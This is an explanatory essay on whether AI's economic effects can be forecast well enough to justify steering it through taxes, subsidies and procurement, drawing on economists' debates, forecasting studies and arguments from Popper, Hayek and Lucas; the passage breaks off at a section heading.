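# Can economists and policymakers foresee AI's long-term effects well enough to steer it?

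## The argument that AI cannot be steered because it cannot be foreseen

Some economists want governments to steer artificial intelligence: to use taxes, subsidies, research funding or rules to change which kinds of AI companies build and employers adopt, so that the technology helps workers instead of replacing them. Critics answer that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do over the long run, and that a government steering on guesswork will probably make things worse. Set out in steps, the critics' argument has three premises:

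1. Institutions that steer AI must rest on forecasts of what different kinds of AI will do over decades.
2. Nobody can make such forecasts accurately enough to be useful.
3. Steering without them does more harm than letting development run and repairing the damage later.

If all three premises hold, governments should leave the direction of AI alone. But any one of them could be false. Steering might work with shorter-term or vaguer forecasts than the critics suppose, experts might foresee more than the critics think, or the damage might come too fast or last too long to repair afterwards.

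The dispute intensified in July 2026, when the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised a short statement on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), listed more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The signatories called for institutions to steer AI in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society", but named no policies. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who has argued for such steering for more than a decade, signed after helping to revise the text. He holds that AI's effects on jobs and democracy depend on choices about how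 to develop it, according to MIT's summary of his article in *Prospect* magazine.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, defends all three premises. On a podcast of the libertarian Cato Institute, he complained that the signatories admit they do not understand what AI will do but ask to steer it anyway. He said economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and he grouped AI with earlier scares such as the population bomb, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass famine. He would rather react to problems as they appear, which is how he thinks flying became safe. He thinks governments that step in early mostly protect existing businesses, and he blames vague fears for shutting off nuclear power for a generation.

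Cochrane made the central inference more sharply in an earlier essay, whose conclusion appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. Acemoglu had written that disrupting complex social relations brings unforeseen consequences, and that society should therefore pay closer attention to the next wave of innovation. Cochrane agreed that the consequences are unforeseen, but concluded that regulators can therefore do nothing about them. As it stands, this inference is too quick, because some precautions do not require a forecast of the specific harm. For example, a landlord can install sprinklers without foreseeing a particular fire.

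Other critics rely on only part of the argument. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who declined to sign, argues in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* that steering requires knowing whether an invention will complement workers or substitute for them, which even inventors do not know. James Watt, in 1765, could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Smith still thinks AI's security threats demand government action, and in Noahpinion's *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* he recommends more power for workers and more redistribution.

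In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues that legislatures that act early have to guess, because they cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that good rules would need. He says the largest firms then shape the rules, which agencies find too cumbersome to update. He would instead have judges apply the old general law of contract, injury and crime, one case at a time.

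The preference for repair assumes that the damage will be slow enough to notice and easy enough to repair. Cochrane bases this assumption on earlier technologies. The tractor, for example, took away most farm work, and the farmers found other things to do. This is also a forecast, because it assumes that AI will follow the pattern of past innovations. Cochrane trusts the historical average over detailed predictions, which is a reasonable position but a weaker one than the second premise, since it allows that something about AI can be foreseen. Korinek disputes the choice of cases. He said in the release from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give only a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

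People's views on foresight also don't determine which side they take. The economist Tyler Cowen signed the statement, though he has treated radical uncertainty about AI as a reason to go ahead with it. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* includes a counter-letter that accepts nearly all of the original, including the claim that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, but replaces its call for steering with one for the capability to respond quickly when trouble comes.

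### Capabilities, economic effects and the effects of policy

"Foreseeing AI" can mean predicting at least three things: what AI will be able to do, how that will affect growth and jobs, or what a given policy would change. Someone who is good at predicting one of these may not be good at predicting another.

Smith gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, who understood neural networks about as well as anyone alive and predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years. Hiring and pay in radiology then boomed. Cochrane argues more generally on the Cato Institute podcast that people who train neural networks well may know where AI is headed over the next six months to a year, but have no special expertise in labour markets. Labour economists, in turn, have no special knowledge of what next year's models will do.

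A capability also exists for some time before it affects the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it measurably affects productivity or employment. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. The delay may be shorter for AI, which spreads as software and might help with its own adoption.

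In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement lies at each stage by asking separately about AI progress, the economy and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the work, which has the same title, lists the respondents as 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would therefore have left most of their disagreement about the economy unresolved.

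The effect of a policy is even harder to foresee in one respect, because it is the difference between two futures and only one of them happens. If a government subsidises one kind of AI and wages rise, nobody observes what wages would have done without the subsidy. Researchers get round this on a small scale with randomised trials, which give a programme to some people and withhold it from others. Forecasts of such trials are fairly good. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economic studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person). Its mean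 squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect found in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing no effect.

This is evidence against any claim that the effects of interventions are inherently unforeseeable, but it is much weaker evidence when the intervention is steering AI. Nearly all the studies in Vivalt's collection were randomised experiments on particular programmes that produced results soon enough to publish. A national policy on the direction of AI has no control group, and its most important effects would take decades to appear.

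### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A forecast states what will happen, all things considered. A conditional forecast states what will happen if a specified event occurs or a specified policy is adopted. A scenario describes one possible future, without any claim that it will happen. Much confusion over AI comes from mistaking one of these for another.

The survey by Karger and colleagues includes scenarios, forecasts and conditional forecasts. The researchers wrote scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can assist in any home or factory. They then asked economists to forecast how likely each scenario was, and the average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress combined. They also asked for conditional forecasts of how the economy would perform in each scenario. Economists put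 annual growth at 3.5% if progress is rapid, while their median forecast with no condition attached was 2.5%. Because the 3.5% applies only to rapid progress, it would be wrong to report that "economists predict 3.5% growth", and slow growth would not refute the figure if AI progress were also slow.

To steer AI, policymakers need pairs of conditional forecasts, one with a policy and one without it. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made so little use of forecasting partly because they lack such forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Karger and colleagues did ask forecasters how six policies would affect output and the share of people in the labour force. Even these questions need careful wording. If governments expand retraining mainly when jobs are disappearing, a forecaster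 asked about employment "if the government expands retraining" may give a low number because the expansion would be a sign of bad times. A careless reader would conclude that retraining destroys jobs.

### Calibration and the Brier score

The second premise is about accuracy, which can be measured when forecasters state probabilities and the outcomes become known. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

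The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 every time by always saying 50%.

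That makes 0.25 a useful score to beat. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance and eighty of them happen, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If only sixty happen, the average is 0.28, and the forecaster would have done better by saying 50% each time. At sixty-five, both approaches score 0.25. Overconfident experts can therefore do worse than someone who always says 50%, and this is the version of the critics' charge that evidence can test. But good calibration alone is little evidence of forecasting skill. If half of all events happen, someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

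Critics tend to conflate two complaints that the formula for the expected Brier score separates. Let *p* be the probability of an event given the best information available, and let *q* be the probability that the forecaster states. The expected score is then *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and skill cannot reduce it without new information. The second term reflects the forecaster's error about the odds, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Critics who call technology inherently unpredictable are claiming that the first term is large. Those who say that experts have a bad record usually mean that the second term is also large, and practice or better methods might reduce it.

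Scoring forecasts requires many resolved ones, and there are hardly any about the long-run effects of AI. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses and warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. The shortage also weakens the critics' case, because a missing track record does not show that the forecasts are bad.

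### Risk, deep uncertainty and what counts as good enough

Economists speak of risk when the odds are known, as in roulette or life insurance. A policymaker can then multiply each outcome by its probability and compare the totals. Under deep uncertainty, policymakers have no agreed numbers for this calculation, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model, or even the list of possible outcomes.

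Transformative AI looks much more like deep uncertainty. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave fairly similar forecasts when asked what they expected, but their range of plausible outcomes widened when they were asked to imagine rapid progress. They knew least about a world of rapid progress, which is what the signatories of the July statement want to prepare for. Cunningham, one of the statement's organisers, described the situation as "driving in the fog".

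Planners in other fields routinely act without agreeing on the odds. Sarma and colleagues point to defence, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 without first settling how likely it is. They can do this because how accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would avert a loss of $50. On average, it saves money whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 2%, so two experts who put that chance at 5% and 40% can still agree to buy it.

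Suppose a government is considering a ban on some type of AI. The ban would avert a harm of 1 if the technology turns out badly and forgo a benefit of 9 if it turns out well, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the bad outcome is above 90%. The same two experts put that probability at 5% and 40%, so neither forecast justifies a ban. If the possible harm is instead nine times the possible benefit, the threshold drops to 10%. The two forecasts then support different decisions, and the experts' forecasting skill matters a great deal. The government also has to forecast which technology to target and roughly how large the harm and benefit would be.

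AI policies fall at different points on this range. Helping displaced workers move between industries is useful whether or not AI disrupts the labour market, as the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. Such help therefore needs little foresight. Taxing one kind of AI while subsidising another is closer to the ban, because the government must tell the two kinds apart before it knows how employers will use either.

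## What steering AI would require policymakers to know

Economists who favour steering AI argue from history. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically enrich ordinary people and that institutions determine who gains from it. One of their main cases is the early Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recount in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, although new machines greatly raised output. The textile mills needed nimble fingers more than skill, so they hired children and unmarried women at low pay. Wages recovered only when railways, new industries and offices created jobs that required new expertise.

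Acemoglu and two fellow economists want governments to encourage AI that creates expert work. They use electricians to show how technologies differ. A robot that installs cable does the electrician's job and makes the electrician's training worth less. Ethernet and fibre optics had the opposite effect, because buildings then needed more cabling and people who knew how to plan it. An electric cable stripper could raise or lower electricians' earnings. Each electrician gets more done, but if the price of the work drops further than the volume rises, electricians earn less. The economists count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

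### So-so technology

Automation usually makes up for some of the work it eliminates. A firm that replaces workers with a cheaper machine can lower its prices, expand or pay its remaining staff more, and the extra spending creates jobs elsewhere. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so technology" when it replaces workers but raises productivity too little to create much new demand for labour.

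The usual example is self-checkout. Customers do the cashier's work, and, as EIG explains, the shop does not save enough to hire shelf-stackers or raise anyone's pay. If a cashier costs $20 an hour and the machine costs $19, the shop stops paying $20 in wages but has only $1 more to spend on anything new. If the machine cost $2, the shop would have $18. A government that discouraged the $19 machine would therefore lose very little output.

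*Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, from the Washington think tank the Tax Foundation, objects that this example omits whatever productive work the cashiers do next. The objection is fair, because whether self-checkout is a so-so technology depends on what happens in the rest of the economy, which nobody can observe from the shop alone.

Firms might buy such machines even when better tools are available. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that some managers automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, and will accept lower total output if the owners' share grows enough. They also think AI companies keep building automation because the companies already know how to sell it, and because many researchers see machines that outdo people at everything as the field's highest goal. They concede that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes to automation,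 and they rely on anecdotes to support their claim that it is too much.

### Korinek and Stiglitz's model

The standard advice in economics is to let firms choose the most productive technology and then redistribute the proceeds. That works if redistribution costs nothing. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that when redistribution is costly, it can be worth giving up some output for a technology that leaves more income with the people who need it.

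The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* has a formula for the right tax on a technology when the government cannot redistribute at all:

τ = −F_ℓA · Cov(u′(cⁱ), ℓⁱ)

Here τ is the tax on each additional unit of the technology, and a negative τ is a subsidy. F_ℓA is how much that unit changes the earnings of each input, such as capital or a kind of labour. Person *i* owns ℓⁱ of each input and consumes cⁱ, and u′(cⁱ) is how much an extra dollar is worth to them, which is larger for poorer people. The covariance is positive for inputs that belong mostly to people who value an extra dollar highly. Under this formula, the government should tax a technology if it lowers the earnings of the inputs that poorer people own, and subsidise it if it raises them.

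Suppose an economy consists of one worker, who supplies all the labour, and one capitalist, who owns all the machines. The government values an extra dollar for the worker four times as much as one for the capitalist. One more unit of automation would reduce the worker's income by 10 cents and raise the capitalist's by 40 cents. Total output would grow by 30 cents, so firms would add the unit. But the government gives the worker's 10 cents the same weight as the capitalist's 40, so it sees no net benefit, and a 30-cent tax on the unit would remove firms' incentive to add it. If the technology instead raised the worker's income by 10 cents and reduced the capitalist's by 40, the same reasoning would justify a 30-cent subsidy.

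Korinek and Stiglitz list what a planner needs to know about an innovation: how far it complements labour, labour's share of the cost of the affected goods, and how well off the affected workers are. A statistics office can supply current figures on incomes and labour's share. Complementarity, F_ℓA in the formula, is much harder to measure because for a new technology it describes wages that nobody has yet paid. If the planner gets its sign wrong, the government subsidises an innovation it should have taxed.

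A tool that makes workers more productive does not necessarily raise their pay. If each worker can do twice as much and customers want only slightly more, employers need fewer workers. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative cost changes. In the model, making capital 1% more effective relative to labour changes the return to capital, relative to wages, by (σ − 1)/σ per cent. Capital's relative return therefore rises by 0.5% if σ is 2 but falls by 1% if σ is 0.5, in which case workers gain relative to capitalists when machines improve. In the 2020 draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz consider values below 1 more plausible for the economy as a whole. With σ below 1, a government that subsidised AI assistants to help workers catch up with capital could make them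 fall further behind.

Even after a technology has been adopted, it can be hard to say whether it helped workers, as the case of drivers shows. Korinek and Stiglitz begin their 2020 draft with navigation systems as an example of technology that helps labour, because people who do not know a city can now work there as drivers. They later suggest that ride-hailing platforms lowered drivers' returns. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, because the average earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. But they add that it gave work to many people who had no better option. Whether ride-hailing was good for workers depends on which workers one counts, and a forecast cannot determine whom to count.

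The model's results on the cost of modest steering are more encouraging. In one version, the planner chooses what share of tasks to automate. If capital makes up 40% of the economy's inputs and labour 60%, firms on their own automate 40% of tasks, which maximises output. If the planner holds automation to 35%, workers' total income rises by nearly 8%. Output falls by only about 0.5%, because the last few tasks were barely worth automating. Raising automation to 45% instead reduces output by about as much, but cuts workers' income by almost 9%. The planner therefore needs to know whether to raise or lower automation, but not the exact amount.

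Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. In their model, the best tax on technology is zero if the government can move a dollar from rich to poor without waste. But if taxing and paying out a dollar wastes 30 cents, a slightly less productive technology that keeps the dollar in workers' wages may be the cheaper way to help them.

They also find that its value rises at first as technology makes labour less valuable, because workers are poorer and each dollar matters more to them. Past a critical threshold it declines, because there is less and less wage income to protect. Raising wages by 10% gives $4,000 to someone who earns $40,000 but only $200 to someone who earns $2,000. Beyond that threshold, the government should rely more on redistribution and steer what innovation it can towards human well-being instead of labour productivity.

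A government needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do to know which side of the threshold it will be on, and the leading advocates of steering disagree about that forecast. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that outperforms people at most work is distant, though they want to prepare for several possible futures. Korinek takes the possibility that it will arrive sooner more seriously. His article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, presents steering partly as a way to give governments time to build other means of distributing income.

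### The technologies of 1870

Noah Smith objects to the estimate of complementarity. In a thought experiment in Noahpinion, he asks the reader to imagine being in 1870 and knowing in advance every major technology of the next half-century, including cars, electricity, telephones and mass production. The reader must sort them into those that will destroy jobs and lower wages and those that will create jobs and raise them. Anyone could have guessed that cars would ruin people who looked after horses, but hardly anyone could have said how many mechanics and factory workers cars would employ, or at what pay. Smith argues that a mathematical model would not have helped, because its results depend on numbers that nobody could have estimated from older and different technologies.

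Smith's argument is stronger than the usual list of failed predictions because his planner fails even with perfect foresight about the inventions. He adds that economists in 1970, with a century of data, would have struggled to isolate the effect of any one invention on the labour market. Several trials have found that generative AI tools make workers more capable, but they do not show whether employers will then want more of those workers or fewer. The advocates' own examples have the same limitation. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a tool from the electrical company Schneider Electric that reportedly halved the time engineers spent on maintenance reports, but they have no data on wages.

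The thought experiment is a weaker objection to narrower kinds of steering. The advocates are more concerned with how technology is designed and used, and nobody today proposes to sort inventions as broad as electricity. They compare two apps for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, while Amazon Flex hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the apps differ little technically, and attribute the difference to the employers' intentions. They also admit that they have "no means to forecast" which approach will prevail. If they are right, a subsidy for the technology behind Empowerment Companion might also fund another app like Amazon Flex. A rule on how employers may monitor their staff would apply to both, so officials would not have to guess which will prevail.

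Workers were far better off in 1970 than in 1870, and Smith concludes that slowing industrial technology would have been a mistake. But he also notes that governments responded to inequality in the early twentieth century with new taxes, welfare states and labour regulations. The century is therefore much stronger evidence for letting technology develop alongside strong redistribution, which is close to what Smith recommends, than for letting it develop without redistribution.

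### Three questions and the telephone operators

EIG turns the objection into three questions that a policymaker would have to answer about any AI product suspected of being so-so. Will it complement workers or substitute for them? Will it make firms more productive, and how will that affect jobs, including jobs at their suppliers and customers? Which later technologies might never appear if the government discourages this one?

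Officials can make some progress on the first two by watching what happens after a product's release, although jobs at other firms are hard to trace to the product. They can't do this for the third, because there is no data on a technology that never appears. The third also means that whether a technology counts as so-so can change, since a machine might deserve the label for twenty years and then become a component of something very valuable.

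EIG gives the example of mechanical telephone switching. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women until AT&T introduced equipment that connected calls automatically. In a study that EIG summarises, the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel P. Gross found lasting harm to the women who were already operators. Many lost their jobs, and years later they were less likely to be working. Those who found new jobs tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards did not suffer lasting harm, and firms in other sectors employed them without a significant fall in wages.

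EIG thinks it was good that the government did not intervene, because mechanical switches led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on. It also cites the episode as a reason to help displaced workers change industries. The study supports this second conclusion well. Nobody needed a theory of twentieth-century telecommunications to see that operators would lose from automatic switching, because they did the switching by hand.

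The first conclusion is more speculative because it depends on what would have happened if the government had slowed the adoption of the switches, which the study could not observe. A tax that delayed them by a few years might not have prevented digital switching decades later. Evidence from one occupation also cannot show how well labour markets would absorb many such shocks at once. Young women found other work because other sectors were hiring, but if AI automates office work generally, those sectors may be automating too.

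### The tax code already steers

Tax rules already influence the direction of technology, even when a government leaves them alone. They change the relative cost of people and machines, and firms respond to that cost when they decide what to automate. This is the best reply to both sets of critics, who write as though governments would be interfering with a neutral process.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated the size of the bias by calculating effective tax rates, which account for deductions and allowances. The effective rate on labour was between 25.5% and 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of new equipment sooner.

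As a simplified example of why the gap matters, suppose a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. If tax adds 30% to the cost of the worker and 5% to that of the machine, the firm pays $130 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine. It therefore buys the machine, even though the machine uses $10 more of the economy's resources. This automation is even worse than so-so automation, and the government can discourage it without knowing how AI will develop.

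Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would have been about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to those rates would have raised employment by 4.02% and reduced the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Overall welfare would have risen by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% of consumption. These calculations required estimates of how strongly people and investors respond to taxes and of how badly labour markets work. Economists argue about those estimates, but they make them from past behaviour and do not have to predict which AI products will succeed.

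The argument also meets a demand from a sympathetic critic, the economist Joshua Gans. In *WTF is pro worker AI*, he argues that the effects of technologies are too hard to predict for governments to promote the ones that sound good for workers. He notes that tools that let less expert people do expert work can reduce experts' pay, but so does education, and nobody calls universal schooling anti-worker. He wants economists to first identify something the market fails to price, as they did with pollution. A tax code that makes machines artificially cheap is a distortion of that kind, and economists can measure it.

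Removing the bias by taxing machinery more is riskier than removing it by taxing labour less. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) rejected an MIT report's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that higher taxes on equipment would reduce wage growth. The 2020 tax paper by Acemoglu and colleagues cites some supporting evidence, a study in which American counties that benefited more from faster depreciation had 2% higher employment than those that benefited less, with no difference in wages. Cheaper equipment apparently brought jobs to those counties, although the comparison doesn't show whether the jobs were new or had moved from elsewhere. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, better machines raise relative wages when σ is below 1, which is another reason for caution.

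Acemoglu and colleagues try to avoid this problem with an automation tax that applies only to machines in tasks where people have the advantage. Set at 10.15%, with other taxes unchanged, it would have raised employment by 1.14%. But a tax office would have to decide which tasks those are, and revise the list whenever AI improved. They also find that even with a perfectly balanced tax code, governments may still have reason to redirect research away from automation. To do that, planners would again have to forecast what different lines of research will do to workers.

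### Which tools need long foresight

A cut in payroll or income tax requires the least knowledge from policymakers. It makes workers cheaper to employ whichever kind of AI prevails, and officials can judge much of its effect within a few years. However, the government must make up the lost revenue elsewhere, and the cut doesn't let it choose what firms invent.

Steering AI through public purchasing requires policymakers to know more, but about a shorter period. American government insurance programmes paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92% of school spending, so the state already has to decide which tools to pay for. It can also change adoption quickly. After Congress offered hospitals incentives in 2009, the share with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest using this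 spending to buy AI that supports nurses and teachers. A school system can try a teaching assistant tool in some classrooms, measure the effects on pupils and staff, and stop buying it if the results are bad. Effects on the number of teachers it employs will take longer to appear.

What officials need to know to steer research funding depends on how narrowly they target it. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024. EIG defends such grants because programme officers do not ask how a technology will affect demand for labour. In INET's article, Korinek instead wants research proposals to include an assessment of labour-market effects. Smith's objection would apply to such assessments of basic research. Experiments on how people and AI work together are easier to assess, because researchers can see within months whether a combination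 makes better decisions than either alone.

Taxes and subsidies for particular kinds of AI need by far the most foresight. To set them with Korinek and Stiglitz's formula, officials must predict how a product will change wages across the economy, and update that prediction as employers find new uses for it. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge the practical difficulties and offer the formula as a guidepost for inventors and unions as well as governments. The critics' first premise is true of these taxes and subsidies, especially if governments mean to keep them for decades, but it is false of lower taxes on labour and largely false of tools that a public body can test before it buys them.

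## Arguments that technological change is unpredictable in principle

Taxing or subsidizing particular kinds of AI makes sense only if someone can predict how they will affect workers. Critics usually cite failed predictions, but those might only mean that the forecasters used bad methods. Several twentieth-century thinkers argued instead that such foresight is impossible in principle, which would mean that better methods cannot help.

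### Popper and future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked thinkers such as Marx who believed they had found laws governing the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's own summary of the argument, which has this core:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
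2. Nobody can scientifically predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise is plausible because predicting a discovery completely would mean making it. Anyone who could have explained in 1900 how to make penicillin would have discovered it. According to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper also argued formally that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. McDonough illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to outrun the food supply. Malthus reasoned from the farming methods of his day and could not allow for methods that nobody had yet invented.

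But the premise holds only for the content of discoveries. People can often predict that researchers will solve a problem, or roughly how fast a technology will improve, without knowing which discoveries will make this possible. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. For decades, chipmakers used this trend, known as Moore's Law, to plan for chips they were still far from designing.

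The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because new knowledge does not affect everything equally. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2050 has already been born, so whatever scientists discover, demographers can put an upper limit on the number of workers of that age. Popper himself accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough gives the example of forecasting growth over the next twelve months if a government makes specified tax cuts, but adds that nobody could be confident about the effects fifty years later.

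Popper's argument is therefore only a minor objection to a payroll tax cut, whose main effects appear within a few years. It is a serious objection to a decades-long tax on one kind of AI, because the right rate depends on what later inventors build with the technology. Noah Smith's planner of 1870 failed even with a complete list of coming inventions, and Popper's argument implies that real planners cannot have such a list.

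Popper insisted that a trend is not a law and can end when the conditions behind it change. This also counts against some of the critics' own beliefs. Cochrane's expectation that workers displaced by AI will find other work, for example, rests on such a trend.

### Hayek and dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek was mainly concerned with facts that already exist but that no one person can collect. Conversable Economist's *Hayek on Decentralized Information in Markets* (2025) traces this argument to his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which uses the market for tin as an example. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and buyers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why it became scarce. To allocate tin as well as the market does, a planner would have to know what each buyer could use instead.

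This is a good reason to let firms decide how to use tin, and probably how to use AI in their own offices. But prices reflect what buyers and sellers expect to gain, and leave out other people's losses. The price of a self-checkout machine depends partly on the wages it will save the shop, but not on what a dismissed cashier loses. And no one in 1870 learned from market prices which inventions would raise wages by 1920. The essay shows that market prices contain more information about present scarcities than a planner has, but it doesn't show that they predict the social effects of technology.

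In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) developed the point into an argument about prediction. He borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver. Scientists can treat some systems with many parts statistically, as when they predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. In a system of "organized complexity", the result also depends on how particular parts connect, so averages are not enough. Hayek put markets in this group. He argued that since nobody can learn all the relevant facts about the people in a market, economists can make only "pattern predictions" about general features of the outcome.

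Hayek compared this to watching a ball game between evenly matched players. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. To predict the winner, the spectator would need to know each player's attention, perceptions and physical condition at every moment. Hayek thought economists were in the same position with unemployment. They could say that it arises when wages and prices are out of line with demand, but they could not calculate which wages would cure it.

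The weakest premise in Hayek's argument is that averages cannot replace individual facts in economics, because sometimes they can. The trial forecasts that Vivalt collected were numerical and fairly accurate, although the language models had no information about individual participants. But a typical trial changes little in the surrounding economy. If AI changes which firms compete, what they buy from one another and which skills they need, it changes the connections that Hayek was worried about. His argument is therefore much stronger against forecasts of economy-wide wages than against forecasts of a single programme's effects.

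Pattern predictions are still enough for some policies. A government needs to know only that firms respond to relative costs to see that removing the tax code's bias towards machines will discourage wasteful automation. Hayek advised acting like a gardener, who provides good conditions for growth, rather than a craftsman, who shapes the product. He also relied on a pattern prediction when he warned that the inflationary policies of his time would make large-scale unemployment likely later, without claiming to know how large or when.

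Other policies depend on a number that policymakers can't infer from the pattern. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, for example, a planner who understands the pattern perfectly still can't tell whether to tax or subsidise better machines without knowing whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1.

### The Lucas critique

Past data may not give a planner such numbers, for a reason the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976. Many statistical relations in economics exist because people have adapted to the policies in force. When a government changes those policies, people make different decisions, and the old relations may no longer hold. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

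Suppose a firm buys 100 machines a year. The government announces a one-year tax break on machines, so the firm brings forward 30 of next year's purchases and buys 130 this year and 70 the next. An analyst who looks only at the first year will conclude that the tax break raises purchases by 30%. If the government then makes the tax break permanent, the firm has no reason to hurry, and its purchases might rise to only 105 a year. The analyst correctly measured the response to the temporary tax break, but that measurement was a poor guide to the response to a permanent one.

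The same difficulty affects pilot programmes for AI policy. An employer who expects a subsidy for worker-friendly tools to end in two years may buy a few tools but won't reorganise the business around them. A permanent subsidy might therefore have a much larger effect than the pilot, or a different kind of effect.

Lucas wanted economists to estimate things that policy does not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and use them to predict how people would respond to a new policy. This is harder with AI because the available technology is changing. Economists estimated the elasticity of substitution from decades in which machines could not draft a contract or write software, and it might be quite different once they can.

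However, the critique does not show that every relation changes much when policy changes. People change their behaviour only if they notice a policy, expect it to last and can act on it. Past responses are probably a reasonable guide to the effects of a small reduction in payroll tax, which resembles many earlier ones, but a large tax on automation has few precedents. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's estimates of ideal tax rates are therefore more reliable about whether to raise or lower current rates than about the exact rates to set.

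### Predictions that change what they predict

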